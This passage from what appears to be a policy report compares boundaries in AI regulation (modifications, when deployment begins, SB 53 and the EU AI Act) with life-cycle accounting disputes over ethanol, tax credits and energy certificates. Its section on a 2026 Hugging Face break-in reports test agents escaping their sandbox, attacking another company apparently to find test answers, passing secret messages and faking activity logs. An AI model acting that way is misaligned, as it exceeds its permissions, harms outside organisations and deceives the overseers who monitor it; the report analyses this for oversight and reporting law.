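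- It has other reasons to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk, for example because the upstream developer warned against it, the model became much more capable in a high-risk domain, or the modification used a great deal of compute.

A developer that met the test would have to register with the authorities and show either that the modification hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that adequate safeguards were in place.

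This test would cover a builder who knowingly turns a regulated model into a much better hacking agent. If "regulated" means subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties, it wouldn't cover the same agent built on a model below that threshold. Nor would it cover companies A, B and C in the chain above, because their starting model was also below the threshold and its developer had only the lighter duties that apply to any general-purpose model. Williams and colleagues deliberately limit the test to regulated models because they want to reinforce existing rules rather than extend them to new models. They also admit that the test leaves developers to judge their own risk.

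Three of the other proposed criteria would measure what a scaffold adds: the improvement in performance, the increase in inference cost and the compute-equivalent gain. A regulator can apply these only after someone has built the agent. Inference cost is the easiest to measure and would flag the LATS agent, which makes many calls, but it would miss Starace's planner-and-reviewer scaffold, which beat a plain loop while producing fewer tokens. Performance is the better criterion, but thousands of small builders would need tests, and someone has to pay for them.

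### Why duties can overlap

In LCA, the shares have to add up to 100 per cent because people add the emissions of different products together. If the frame and the bicycle were each assigned all 11 kilograms, a country's total would include emissions that never happened. A legal duty to prevent harm doesn't have to be split this way, because two parties can each have the whole duty without anyone counting a harm twice.

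The invented attack from the start of the report, with its 20 per cent chance of success for a strong model in good scaffolding and 1 per cent if either is missing, shows why this can make sense. Either the model's developer or the scaffold's author could cut the chance from 20 per cent to 1 by withholding its part:

reduction available to each party = (20 − 1) ÷ 20 = 95%

The two figures add up to 190 per cent, which means the regulator has two separate opportunities to prevent the same attack and can use both. A total of 190 per cent would be an error in an inventory.

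Overlapping duties are most useful when the two parties check independently. Suppose each party's tests miss 20 per cent of the dangerous faults they look for. If the regulator gives each party half the faults to look for, together they miss 20 per cent. If both look for all the faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. This benefit disappears if the second party copies the first one's report. It also disappears if each party checks less carefully because the other is checking too, and their individual miss rates rise to about 45 per cent. Together they then miss 20 per cent again, with twice as much testing as if they had divided the work.

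Other industries use overlapping duties in this way. Williams and colleagues describe how a company that fits new wingtips to a certified aircraft must show that the change is compatible with the original design and that the whole aircraft remains safe. The AI equivalent would be a scaffold builder testing the complete agent even though the developer has already tested the model. Minor changes to an aircraft need less scrutiny, while fundamental ones can require a completely new certificate.

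Compensation is closer to LCA. In many legal systems, someone injured by two careless parties can claim the full amount from either, but can collect it only once. The parties must then divide the cost between themselves, and a model's developer and its customer can agree in advance by contract how to do this. Lawmakers therefore need an allocation rule for damages, while for safety tests and incident reports they can choose how much duplication is worthwhile.

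### Where to place the duties

Two arguments favour placing duties upstream, on the original developer. The first is that the developer knows how it trained the model, has tested it and can usually afford more tests. The second is that a regulator can supervise a handful of developers much more easily than their many customers. In March 2025 Williams and colleagues counted over 900,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, many of them apparently modifications of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify the models, grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023.

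A developer that keeps its weights private can also vet customers, restrict fine-tuning, watch for attempts to remove safeguards and withdraw access. Williams and colleagues give the example of blocking, or first checking, any fine-tuning that uses more than 10 per cent of the original compute. If the original developer had offered the model only as a service, that limit would have stopped or flagged each company in the chain.

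A developer can't foresee every tool that someone will connect to its model. If it is liable for everything its customers do, it may protect itself by forbidding useful modifications or storing customers' conversations for long periods. The regulator would also have no direct way to act against a customer who evades the developer's controls. An upstream company could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids the parent to do, though Williams and colleagues note that the law could hold whoever controls the work responsible.

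Downstream parties have context that the model's developer lacks. A hospital's software supplier knows which patients its product will advise, and a scaffold's author knows what happens when a command fails. The deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work, decides whether the agent gets a test account or the administrator's password. That decision may matter more than another month of training, and the developer usually has no part in it.

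Many downstream firms know little about the underlying model. A small firm may weaken a safeguard without noticing, and if it can access the model only through an online service, it may be unable to repair the damage. If the law requires such a firm to assess the model from scratch, it may give up, or ignore the law and hope that an overstretched regulator never finds it. Downstream duties therefore depend on requiring the original developer to share test results and warn about risky modifications.

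Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance for everyone and binding duties for upstream developers. They would add duties for a small group of downstream developers if harms from modified models showed that this wasn't enough. In early 2025 they found surprisingly few verifiable examples of such harm, partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it. Waiting for examples works poorly for rare attacks with many victims, because the first clear example could be the disaster the duties were meant to prevent.

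The division of duties also depends on how the developer releases the model. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer should have most of the duties that concern the model, and deployers should answer for the permissions they grant. A developer that publishes the weights can act mainly before release, by testing the model as a capable modifier would use it, with the safeguards removed and good scaffolding added. After release, only modifiers, deployers and the sites that host the files can act. Criminals among them won't register with a regulator, but a duty to register would let the authorities act against any they discover before an attack.

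## Whether internal use and testing count as deployment

A developer's duties can depend on how it releases a model, but a model can do harm before release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. California officials decided that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to it, partly because they disagree about when deployment begins.

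### Possible starting points

Deployment could begin when training ends, when the developer's staff start using the model, when outsiders first get access, or when the developer places the model on the market. Suppose a large company takes one model through all these stages in a year.

| Date | Event | Effect under current law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Training ends | No new duty, though notification in the EU may already be due |
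| 1 March | Staff start using the model to write code | SB 53's rules on internal use apply. The position in the EU is disputed |
| 1 April | An outside evaluator tests it | Not deployment under SB 53 |
| 1 June | American customers get access | Deployment under SB 53 |
| 1 September | European customers get access | Placing on the market under the AI Act |

The company's staff use this model for three months before California counts it as deployed, and for six months before it reaches the European market.

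A regulator could reasonably date deployment from any of four events. Once training ends, there is a finished set of weights to steal, although developers also save and test unfinished versions during training. Internal use can give the model access to the company's code and network. Outside access lets strangers choose what the model does, and a sale is the easiest event for a regulator to prove.

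Life cycle assessment (LCA) distinguishes between boundaries like these. A cradle-to-gate study stops when the product leaves the factory, while a cradle-to-grave study also covers use and disposal. An aluminium producer can reasonably publish a cradle-to-gate figure because it doesn't know whether its customers will make window frames or drink cans. A parent choosing nappies needs a cradle-to-grave figure because most of a cloth nappy's environmental burden comes after the sale. Either boundary is legitimate if the analyst states the study's purpose and nobody uses the figure for a different purpose.

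A training-compute total measures roughly what goes into a model before release, while a rule whose duties begin at release covers only what happens afterward. That starting point suits a duty to give customers instructions, but it doesn't suit a duty to contain a model during tests, because most tests happen before release.

### What European law covers before release

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place them on the EU market. A company does this when it first supplies a model there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

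"Putting into service" also triggers the Act's rules for AI systems, and it includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. A company that gives its engineers in Dublin a finished coding agent may therefore put a system into service without selling anything. This trigger doesn't apply to a model on its own, but a recital in the Act's preamble says that a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission has confirmed that the rules for systems and models also apply to agents.

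The Act then exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts any research, testing or development activity on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

Matteo Pistillo has argued in a legal memorandum that the Act can cover internal deployment, based on its scope rules and definitions. If the Dublin engineers use their agent every day to write the company's commercial software, the company has supplied the agent for its own use, and the work is arguably essential to a product that others buy. The exemption for purely scientific work doesn't fit because the agent's purpose is partly commercial, and daily production work isn't testing. The Act also applies to companies outside the Union if people use their systems' output there, so it might cover an agent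 in San Francisco that writes software for European customers.

On the opposing reading, a developer's use of its own unreleased model is part of developing that model, and the exemption covers "any" such activity. Nothing reaches a market while the model stays inside the company. The company could also deny that the agent is essential, since its engineers could write the code themselves or use another model.

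Pistillo's reading is more persuasive for routine production work than for research on the model itself. Many cases fall in between. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, describes the boundary between laboratory research and real-world use as blurred. For example, technical checks unrelated to a clinical purpose may still be development, while other on-site trials could count as real-world testing.

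A court that accepted Pistillo's reading would still have to treat a hacking test separately. When OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, the company was measuring what they could do, not using them for production work. Such testing is much closer to the activity the exemption was written for.

### What SB 53 requires before release

The California Legislature defined "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Giving a model to an outside company mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report while only its staff and evaluators use the model.

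Other duties start earlier. A large developer's safety framework must explain how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing.

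The statute doesn't define "extensively". A hundred engineers using a model every day would presumably count as extensive use, and so might one researcher running ten thousand copies overnight. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, identify a more general problem with duties that depend on a risk assessment. Unless the law sets minimum requirements for the assessment, a company has a reason to do a less rigorous one, or none.

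SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models, whether or not the models have been deployed. The state's reporting form must include whether the incident was associated with internal use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and was running the agents in a closed environment without general internet access. The agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test's answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

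Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had publicly connected the attack to its own testing. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) identifies them as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, while KQED cites a Bloomberg report that three models were involved.

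The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar cases. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access from test environments by late September. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic and Meta cases either.

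### Why California's law didn't require a report

Accounts differ on why an incident connected with Hugging Face fell outside regulation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has blamed the compute threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, which suggests that the problem was the lack of a release. State officials and most of the legal commentary point to the definition of a reportable incident, and the statute's text best supports this explanation.

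Lack of a release can't be the reason, because the reporting duty covers unreleased frontier models. Compute might be the reason. If none of the models took more than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 wouldn't require a report whatever they did, and public accounts of the incident don't give their training totals. The definitions also leave a gap for unfinished models. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a run it intends to take above 10^26 operations, but the model becomes a frontier model only when its training has passed that total. An accident halfway through the run may therefore not involve a frontier model.

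If the models did exceed the threshold, the incident must still fit one of four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

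Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. Legislators chose to make the law this narrow. A California Assembly analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

The deception category excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment and, as Arnold and Llerena point out, not to make agents deceive the company or attack a real business. The exclusion better fits an earlier Anthropic test, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Claude Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message.

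When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs now strengthen the case for deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the catastrophic-risk condition would be the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited damage is much less serious than mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. A prosecutor could reply that the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the possible causes of a catastrophe, and that these agents did both.

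Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Snow meant the threshold for an incident, not for compute. The office reached this view before METR and Redwood Research published their findings later that month. The same question will arise in New York and Illinois, whose laws define a critical safety incident identically.

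State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Other laws may still apply. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, and a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

### The European enquiries

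On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts, which advises it on AI models, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Five days later the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that its AI Office had sent companies requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient.

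The legal dispute is about the exemption for testing before release. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both sides from a Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks it would be a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the law in the testing phase, but said it can enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

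Scannell has the better argument about the Act's wording. The definition requires supply, and an escaped agent can affect a market without anyone having supplied it to that market. The exception for real-world testing doesn't clearly help the Commission either, because it was written for planned trials.

The Commission has a stronger case if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU when the agents broke out, because the exemption covers only activity before release. The public accounts leave the dates unclear. Fortune called Sol "newly released" in late July, while Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market.

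The Commission could also rely on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach would be easiest if the unreleased model came from the same pre-training run as a model already on the market, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after that run as part of one model's lifecycle. For a new model, the Commission would first have to show that the provider had any duties.

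Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Among other things, it wants to know whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

### Whether the line should move earlier

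The Hugging Face case is good evidence that risk can arise before release. Arnold and Llerena expect more such cases, because developers are likely to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. Their internal models are often more capable than the public ones and may run with fewer safeguards, especially in tests of dangerous abilities.

A company may also keep its strongest models internal for a long time. If it uses them to speed up its own research, the gap between its internal and public models could widen, and a rule that applies only from release would cover less and less of what the company can do. Public tests won't reveal the change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is accelerating AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies.

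Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. A company that admits to an accident invites investigations and lawsuits that it might avoid by keeping quiet. When KQED published its account, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers known to have disclosed containment failures. They may have had more failures than other developers, or they may only have been more open about them.

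Drawing the line earlier would burden research, though. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act often fails to account for how AI researchers work, despite its exemptions. Researchers constantly run unfinished models, and having to document each one as if it were a product would slow down research, including safety research.

Containing the models also costs money. OpenAI said that tighter security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has nevertheless asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a suspicion that these requirements would help OpenAI keep its lead. A large company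 has already paid for such systems, and Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in the article, doubts that its competitors could absorb the cost as easily. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 would spare small firms the expense but leave their test environments unsupervised.

Confidentiality is a problem for any report about an unreleased model, because the report might reveal a trade secret or describe an unfixed weakness. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests and limits access to reports on internal use. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. However, they criticise state laws that stop officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, because the federal government may need that information most.

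Vague reporting triggers may be the hardest problem. "First internal use" could mean the first time an engineer types a question into a half-trained model, which happens during almost every training run. A developer may need a long investigation to establish whether "loss of control" or "deception" occurred. Arnold and Llerena object to making people settle such questions before they file a report, since the report is meant to provide the facts.

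OpenAI's proposal has a clearer trigger. A developer would have to watch for any behaviour by its models that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. This covers the attack on Hugging Face without requiring anyone to decide whether the agents intended to deceive. The proposal would not cover an agent that damaged its developer's own network or stole its own weights, though either could be a warning of something worse.

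The duties can begin at different times, just as a life-cycle assessment can use different boundaries for different purposes. A developer could have to secure its test environment from the first risky experiment and report any intrusion into someone else's systems, whether or not the model was on sale. The duty to provide customer instructions can begin when the model goes on sale. For routine internal use, Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports, because a deadline tied to release can encourage companies to rush their assessments.

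Ziosi and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may entrench a bad policy if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. This dilemma is less of a problem for a duty to report break-ins than for a duty to adopt particular safeguards, because reports provide evidence even if the law later needs changing.

### Voluntary controls and embedded evaluators

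On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The accord covers both training and deployment, so it applies to test environments that the AI Act may not cover.

It asks companies for four layers of control. They should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, and make sure the models don't hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside evaluator should also assess it. A committee of independent board members should oversee the results and make sure someone fixes the problems.

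The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The article also mentions that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These evaluators publish independently within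 an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators can study a model months before release, and an SB 53 transparency report can't help anyone do that. METR has already published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. Outsiders still have to take some of the evidence on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR had no requested redactions to comment on, but it noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

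The agreed scope of an investigation can matter more than the right to publish its findings. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to an 18-day period from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. This let them describe the agents' actions in detail but not report on whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

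## How boundary rules change behaviour and get exploited

A company that sets the scope of an investigation can influence its findings. Similarly, a company subject to a rule can sometimes influence how the rule applies to it, by arguing for a system boundary that suits it or by moving activities outside that boundary. To study these effects, environmental analysts distinguish between two kinds of assessment.

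An attributional assessment estimates the share of the world's environmental burdens that belongs to a product, while a consequential assessment estimates what changes in the world because of a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region's power stations emit an average of 300 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, but only a gas-fired station emitting 450 grams has spare capacity. An attributional study would count 300 grams for each kilowatt-hour a new factory uses, but a consequential study would count 450, because the gas-fired station would generate the extra electricity.

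The National Academies' *Current Methods for Life-Cycle Analyses of Low-Carbon Transportation Fuels* (2022) recommends attributional analysis for assigning emissions to products and consequential analysis for judging a policy. It warns that a fuel with low attributed emissions could still raise total emissions once more people use it. A compute threshold is attributional, since it adds up the operations that belong to a model. Judging whether the threshold makes anyone safer requires consequential analysis, because the answer depends on how developers respond.

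### Ethanol and land cleared elsewhere

Before 2008, most life-cycle assessments (LCAs) found that corn ethanol modestly reduced greenhouse gases. They credited the fuel with the carbon that corn absorbs as it grows, but mostly left out the effect of taking that corn away from the food supply. *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* (Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues, 2008) called this accounting "one-sided" and used a model of world agriculture to estimate the missing effect, known as indirect land-use change.

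They assumed that the United States would make an extra 56 billion litres of ethanol a year, using corn from 12.8 million hectares. The animal feed left over from distilling would replace about a third of the feed lost. American corn exports would fall by 62 per cent, and farmers in other countries, who generally get lower yields, would plant more to make up the difference. In total, farmers would bring 10.8 million hectares of forest, savanna and grassland into cultivation, releasing an average of 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per hectare:

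total release = 10.8 million × 351 ≈ 3.8 billion tonnes

release per litre over 30 years = 3.8 billion tonnes ÷ (30 × 56 billion litres) ≈ 2.3 kg

A litre provides about 21.4 megajoules, not counting heat lost as water vapour, so this comes to roughly 105 grams per megajoule. Searchinger and colleagues reported 104. Without land-use change, they put ethanol at 74 grams per megajoule and gasoline at 92, so ethanol emitted 20 per cent less. With land-use change included, ethanol rose to 177 grams, 93 per cent more than gasoline.

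The result depends on the choice of 30 years. Over 100 years, the same clearing would add only 31 grams per megajoule, and ethanol would be about 14 per cent worse than gasoline. Ethanol would break even after 167 years.

Later official estimates were much lower. *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) compares three of them with its own estimate, which covers only land in the United States.

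| Estimate | Land-use change (g per megajoule) | Ethanol in total (g per megajoule) | Compared with gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 | 177 | +93% |
| US Environmental Protection Agency, 2010 projection for 2022 | 26.3 | 73.2 | −21% |
| California's fuel standard, 2019 | 19.8 | 71.0 | −24% |
| GREET, a US government laboratory's model, 2020 | 7.4 | 53.6 | −42% |
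| The agency's projection with Lark and colleagues' domestic figure | 68.8 | 115.7 | +24% |

The federal fuel programme requires conventional biofuels to emit at least 20 per cent less greenhouse gas than gasoline. The agency's projection was within the limit by about 1.3 grams, so a 5 per cent higher estimate of land-use emissions would have put it over.

Lark and colleagues compared actual land use between 2008 and 2016 with an estimate of what farmers would have done without the programme's expansion. They estimated that the expansion raised corn prices by 31 per cent, with a margin of error from 5 to 70 per cent, and increased cropland by a net 2.1 million hectares. They describe the last row of the table as a partial revision, because a proper comparison would recalculate everything within one boundary. Other researchers disputed the price analysis, and *Reply to Falconi et al* (Lark,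 Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) defended it.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the models treat land. Plevin, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Choices in land representation materially affect modeled biofuel carbon intensity estimates*, ran three versions of one model that differed in which land farmers could convert. This choice had received less attention than the economic assumptions, but it was among the strongest influences on the result. There is good evidence that ethanol causes some land clearing, but the amount is so uncertain that the fuel could either help or harm the climate.

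Counting indirect land-use change in a fuel rule may also cut emissions less than the size of the dispute suggests. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The social inefficiency of regulating indirect land use change due to biofuels*, simulated a national fuel standard from 2007 to 2027 and found that adding a factor for indirect land-use change cut cumulative emissions by only a further 1.3 to 2.6 per cent.

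### How Congress changed the boundary

Since 2025 American producers of clean transport fuels have been able to claim a tax credit known as 45Z. A producer that meets the labour requirements gets up to $1 per gallon, before inflation adjustments, multiplied by

emissions factor = (50 − emissions rate) ÷ 50

where the rate is in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per million British thermal units, and the factor is rounded to the nearest tenth. The IRS's *Section 45Z Clean Fuel Production Credit* (2026), a proposed rule, explains that the tax law takes its definition of life cycle emissions from the Clean Air Act. That definition includes "significant emissions from land use changes". In July 2025 Congress added a clause that removes indirect land-use change from the rate for fuel produced after the end of that year.

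Take an ethanol plant with a rate of 45, of which 7.8 is land-use change, the figure in the 2020 version of GREET:

with land-use change: (50 − 45) ÷ 50 = 0.1, or 10 cents per gallon

without it: (50 − 37.2) ÷ 50 = 0.256, rounded to 0.3, or 30 cents per gallon

A plant producing 100 million gallons a year would get $30 million instead of $10 million without changing anything about its fuel.

The accountancy firm PwC reports that an official model released in June 2026 incorporates the changes. By late September the final rule was in its last stages, according to AgWired's *Ethanol Report on 45Z Opportunities* (2026). The tax authorities had also begun to let producers claim lower emissions for corn grown with certain farming practices. The credit can therefore rise when a supplier adopts these practices, but it no longer falls when demand for corn leads someone else to clear land.

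With the exclusion, Congress in effect set the estimate at zero, which is below even the lowest figure in the table. An ethanol producer in Iowa can't control a farmer in Brazil, and a tax credit that depends on a disputed economic model is hard to plan around, but these are arguments for a cautious estimate or a separate land policy.

### Renewable energy certificates

Emissions reporting has a similar problem with electricity. In many countries, the owner of a wind farm receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour the farm generates and can sell it separately from the power. A company that buys enough certificates can report that its electricity caused no emissions, even if its local grid runs on coal.

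The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose accounting standards most large companies follow, requires two emissions figures for purchased electricity. The location-based figure uses the local grid's average emissions, and the market-based figure is based on the company's contracts and certificates, as *Addressing the challenges of scope 2 emissions reporting* (2022) explains. The paper is from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which certifies companies' climate goals.

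Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions* describes a 2022 study by Anders Bjørn and colleagues of 115 companies with certified climate goals. Between 2015 and 2019 the companies reported a 31 per cent cut in emissions from purchased energy. Two-thirds of that cut came from renewable energy certificates and was unlikely to be real, according to the University of Edinburgh Business School (2022), where one of the researchers works. Accounting Today's *Companies’ climate goals in jeopardy from flawed energy credits* puts the cut without certificates at 10 per cent. If companies continued this way, 42 per cent of their promised reductions would not be real.

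These figures are based on the assumption that the certificates do not change how much renewable power anyone generates. That assumption is reasonable for a cheap certificate from an old hydroelectric dam, which would run anyway, but less reasonable when a buyer's long contract helps finance a new wind farm.

Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, recalculated the figures of 206 companies under three stricter rules, which would require certificates to come from nearby, from newer plants or with a long-term power contract. Up to half of the companies would then fall behind on their targets. But a small group would look better, because over time they had replaced doubtful certificates with ones that met the stricter rules, an improvement the existing rules did not credit.

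Revising the accounting rules has been slow. The work began in 2022, and about 45 experts spent two years drafting proposals, according to the GHG Protocol's summary of feedback (2026). The main proposals would match certificates to consumption hour by hour, so a solar certificate from noon would no longer cover electricity used at midnight. They would also require that the power could have reached the buyer, which the GHG Protocol calls deliverability.

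The consultation closed in January 2026 after nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Most objections concerned hourly matching, which some respondents wanted to make optional because of the cost of managing and auditing the data. The news site Trellis reports that the experts are working on a compromise and that SBTi has made hourly matching optional for now. The GHG Protocol now plans a single standard with ISO. It had expected to publish the final standard in 2027, but Morrison (2026) reports that a further consultation is due in the second quarter of that year, so the final version will probably come later.

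The protocol is also developing separate consequential reporting, in which companies would state how their actions changed emissions outside their own inventories. A company could then get credit for helping to build a wind farm without claiming that the farm supplies its offices.

### What people mean by gaming

People call several quite different things gaming, and each needs a different response.

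A company may choose a boundary that improves its published figure without changing its product, as in the diaper studies that each industry paid for. GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting* (2023) says corporate carbon accounting rules give companies "enormous flexibility" over boundaries, so that each inventory has effectively been "bespoke". The usual remedy is to fix the boundary in advance or to make companies publish the result under several boundaries.

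A company may instead change its operations to suit the boundary. This can be what regulators wanted, as when a distillery burns less gas to qualify for a larger credit. But it can also move the harm outside the boundary. Searchinger and colleagues predicted that a ban on biofuels grown directly on cleared forest would accomplish little, because fuel producers would comply by buying corn from existing fields and food growers would clear the forest instead. Buying certificates from an old dam is similar, since the purchase is real but the dam generates no additional power as a result. Honest reporting doesn't solve this problem, because the reports are already accurate, so the rule has to count the harm where it now occurs.

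Industries lobby over where a boundary is drawn. In February 2022 the ethanol trade group Growth Energy sent the US Environmental Protection Agency a 643-page comment, much of it arguing for lower land-use figures (Growth Energy, 2022). The agency could weigh that evidence and later change its mind. Once a statute excludes the whole category, as the 2025 tax law does, better evidence no longer affects the credit. The head of the Renewable Fuels Association, another trade group, listed the exclusion among the law's "important improvements", according to OPIS's *Treasury Releases 45Z Guidance, Excluding 'Qualified Sale' Restrictions*. This lobbying is legal and open, and the lobbyists may be right about the science, but the industry that benefits usually has far more reason to take part than anyone else.

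### Whether the safeguards worked

ISO 14044 sets its strictest requirements for public claims that a product is environmentally better than, or equal to, a competitor's. The study behind such a claim must use the same functional unit and equivalent boundaries for both products, test how sensitive the result is to its assumptions, and pass review by a panel of at least three people led by an independent chair.

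This requirement prevents the crudest comparisons, such as counting the power stations behind one product and not the other, but it doesn't settle which boundary is right. The ethanol studies by Searchinger and colleagues and by Lark and colleagues both passed review at leading journals, yet official analyses reached the opposite conclusion. The requirement also doesn't apply to a company that publishes only its own figure and leaves the comparison to readers. For example, readers can compare Google's energy per prompt with Mistral's footprint per reply, although the two figures measure different services.

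Product category rules go further by fixing the functional unit, boundary and allocation method for a whole type of product. Manufacturers publish environmental product declarations based on these rules. But several organisations write them, sometimes for the same product. *Comparing product category rules from different programs* (Subramanian et al., 2012) examined duplicate rules for products such as laundry detergent and found differences in scope, system boundaries and the impacts covered. ISO's standard for these declarations requires each one to carry a warning that declarations from different programmes may not be comparable. A buyer can safely compare two detergents only if both manufacturers followed the same rules, and even then the underlying data may differ.

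Sensitivity analysis has a mixed record. Searchinger and colleagues tested a case much more favourable to ethanol, in which higher yields replaced a fifth of the lost grain, each cleared hectare released half as much carbon and better technology doubled the fuel's other savings. Ethanol still took 34 years to break even. Their changes to yields and carbon imply a land-use figure of

104 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 42 grams per megajoule

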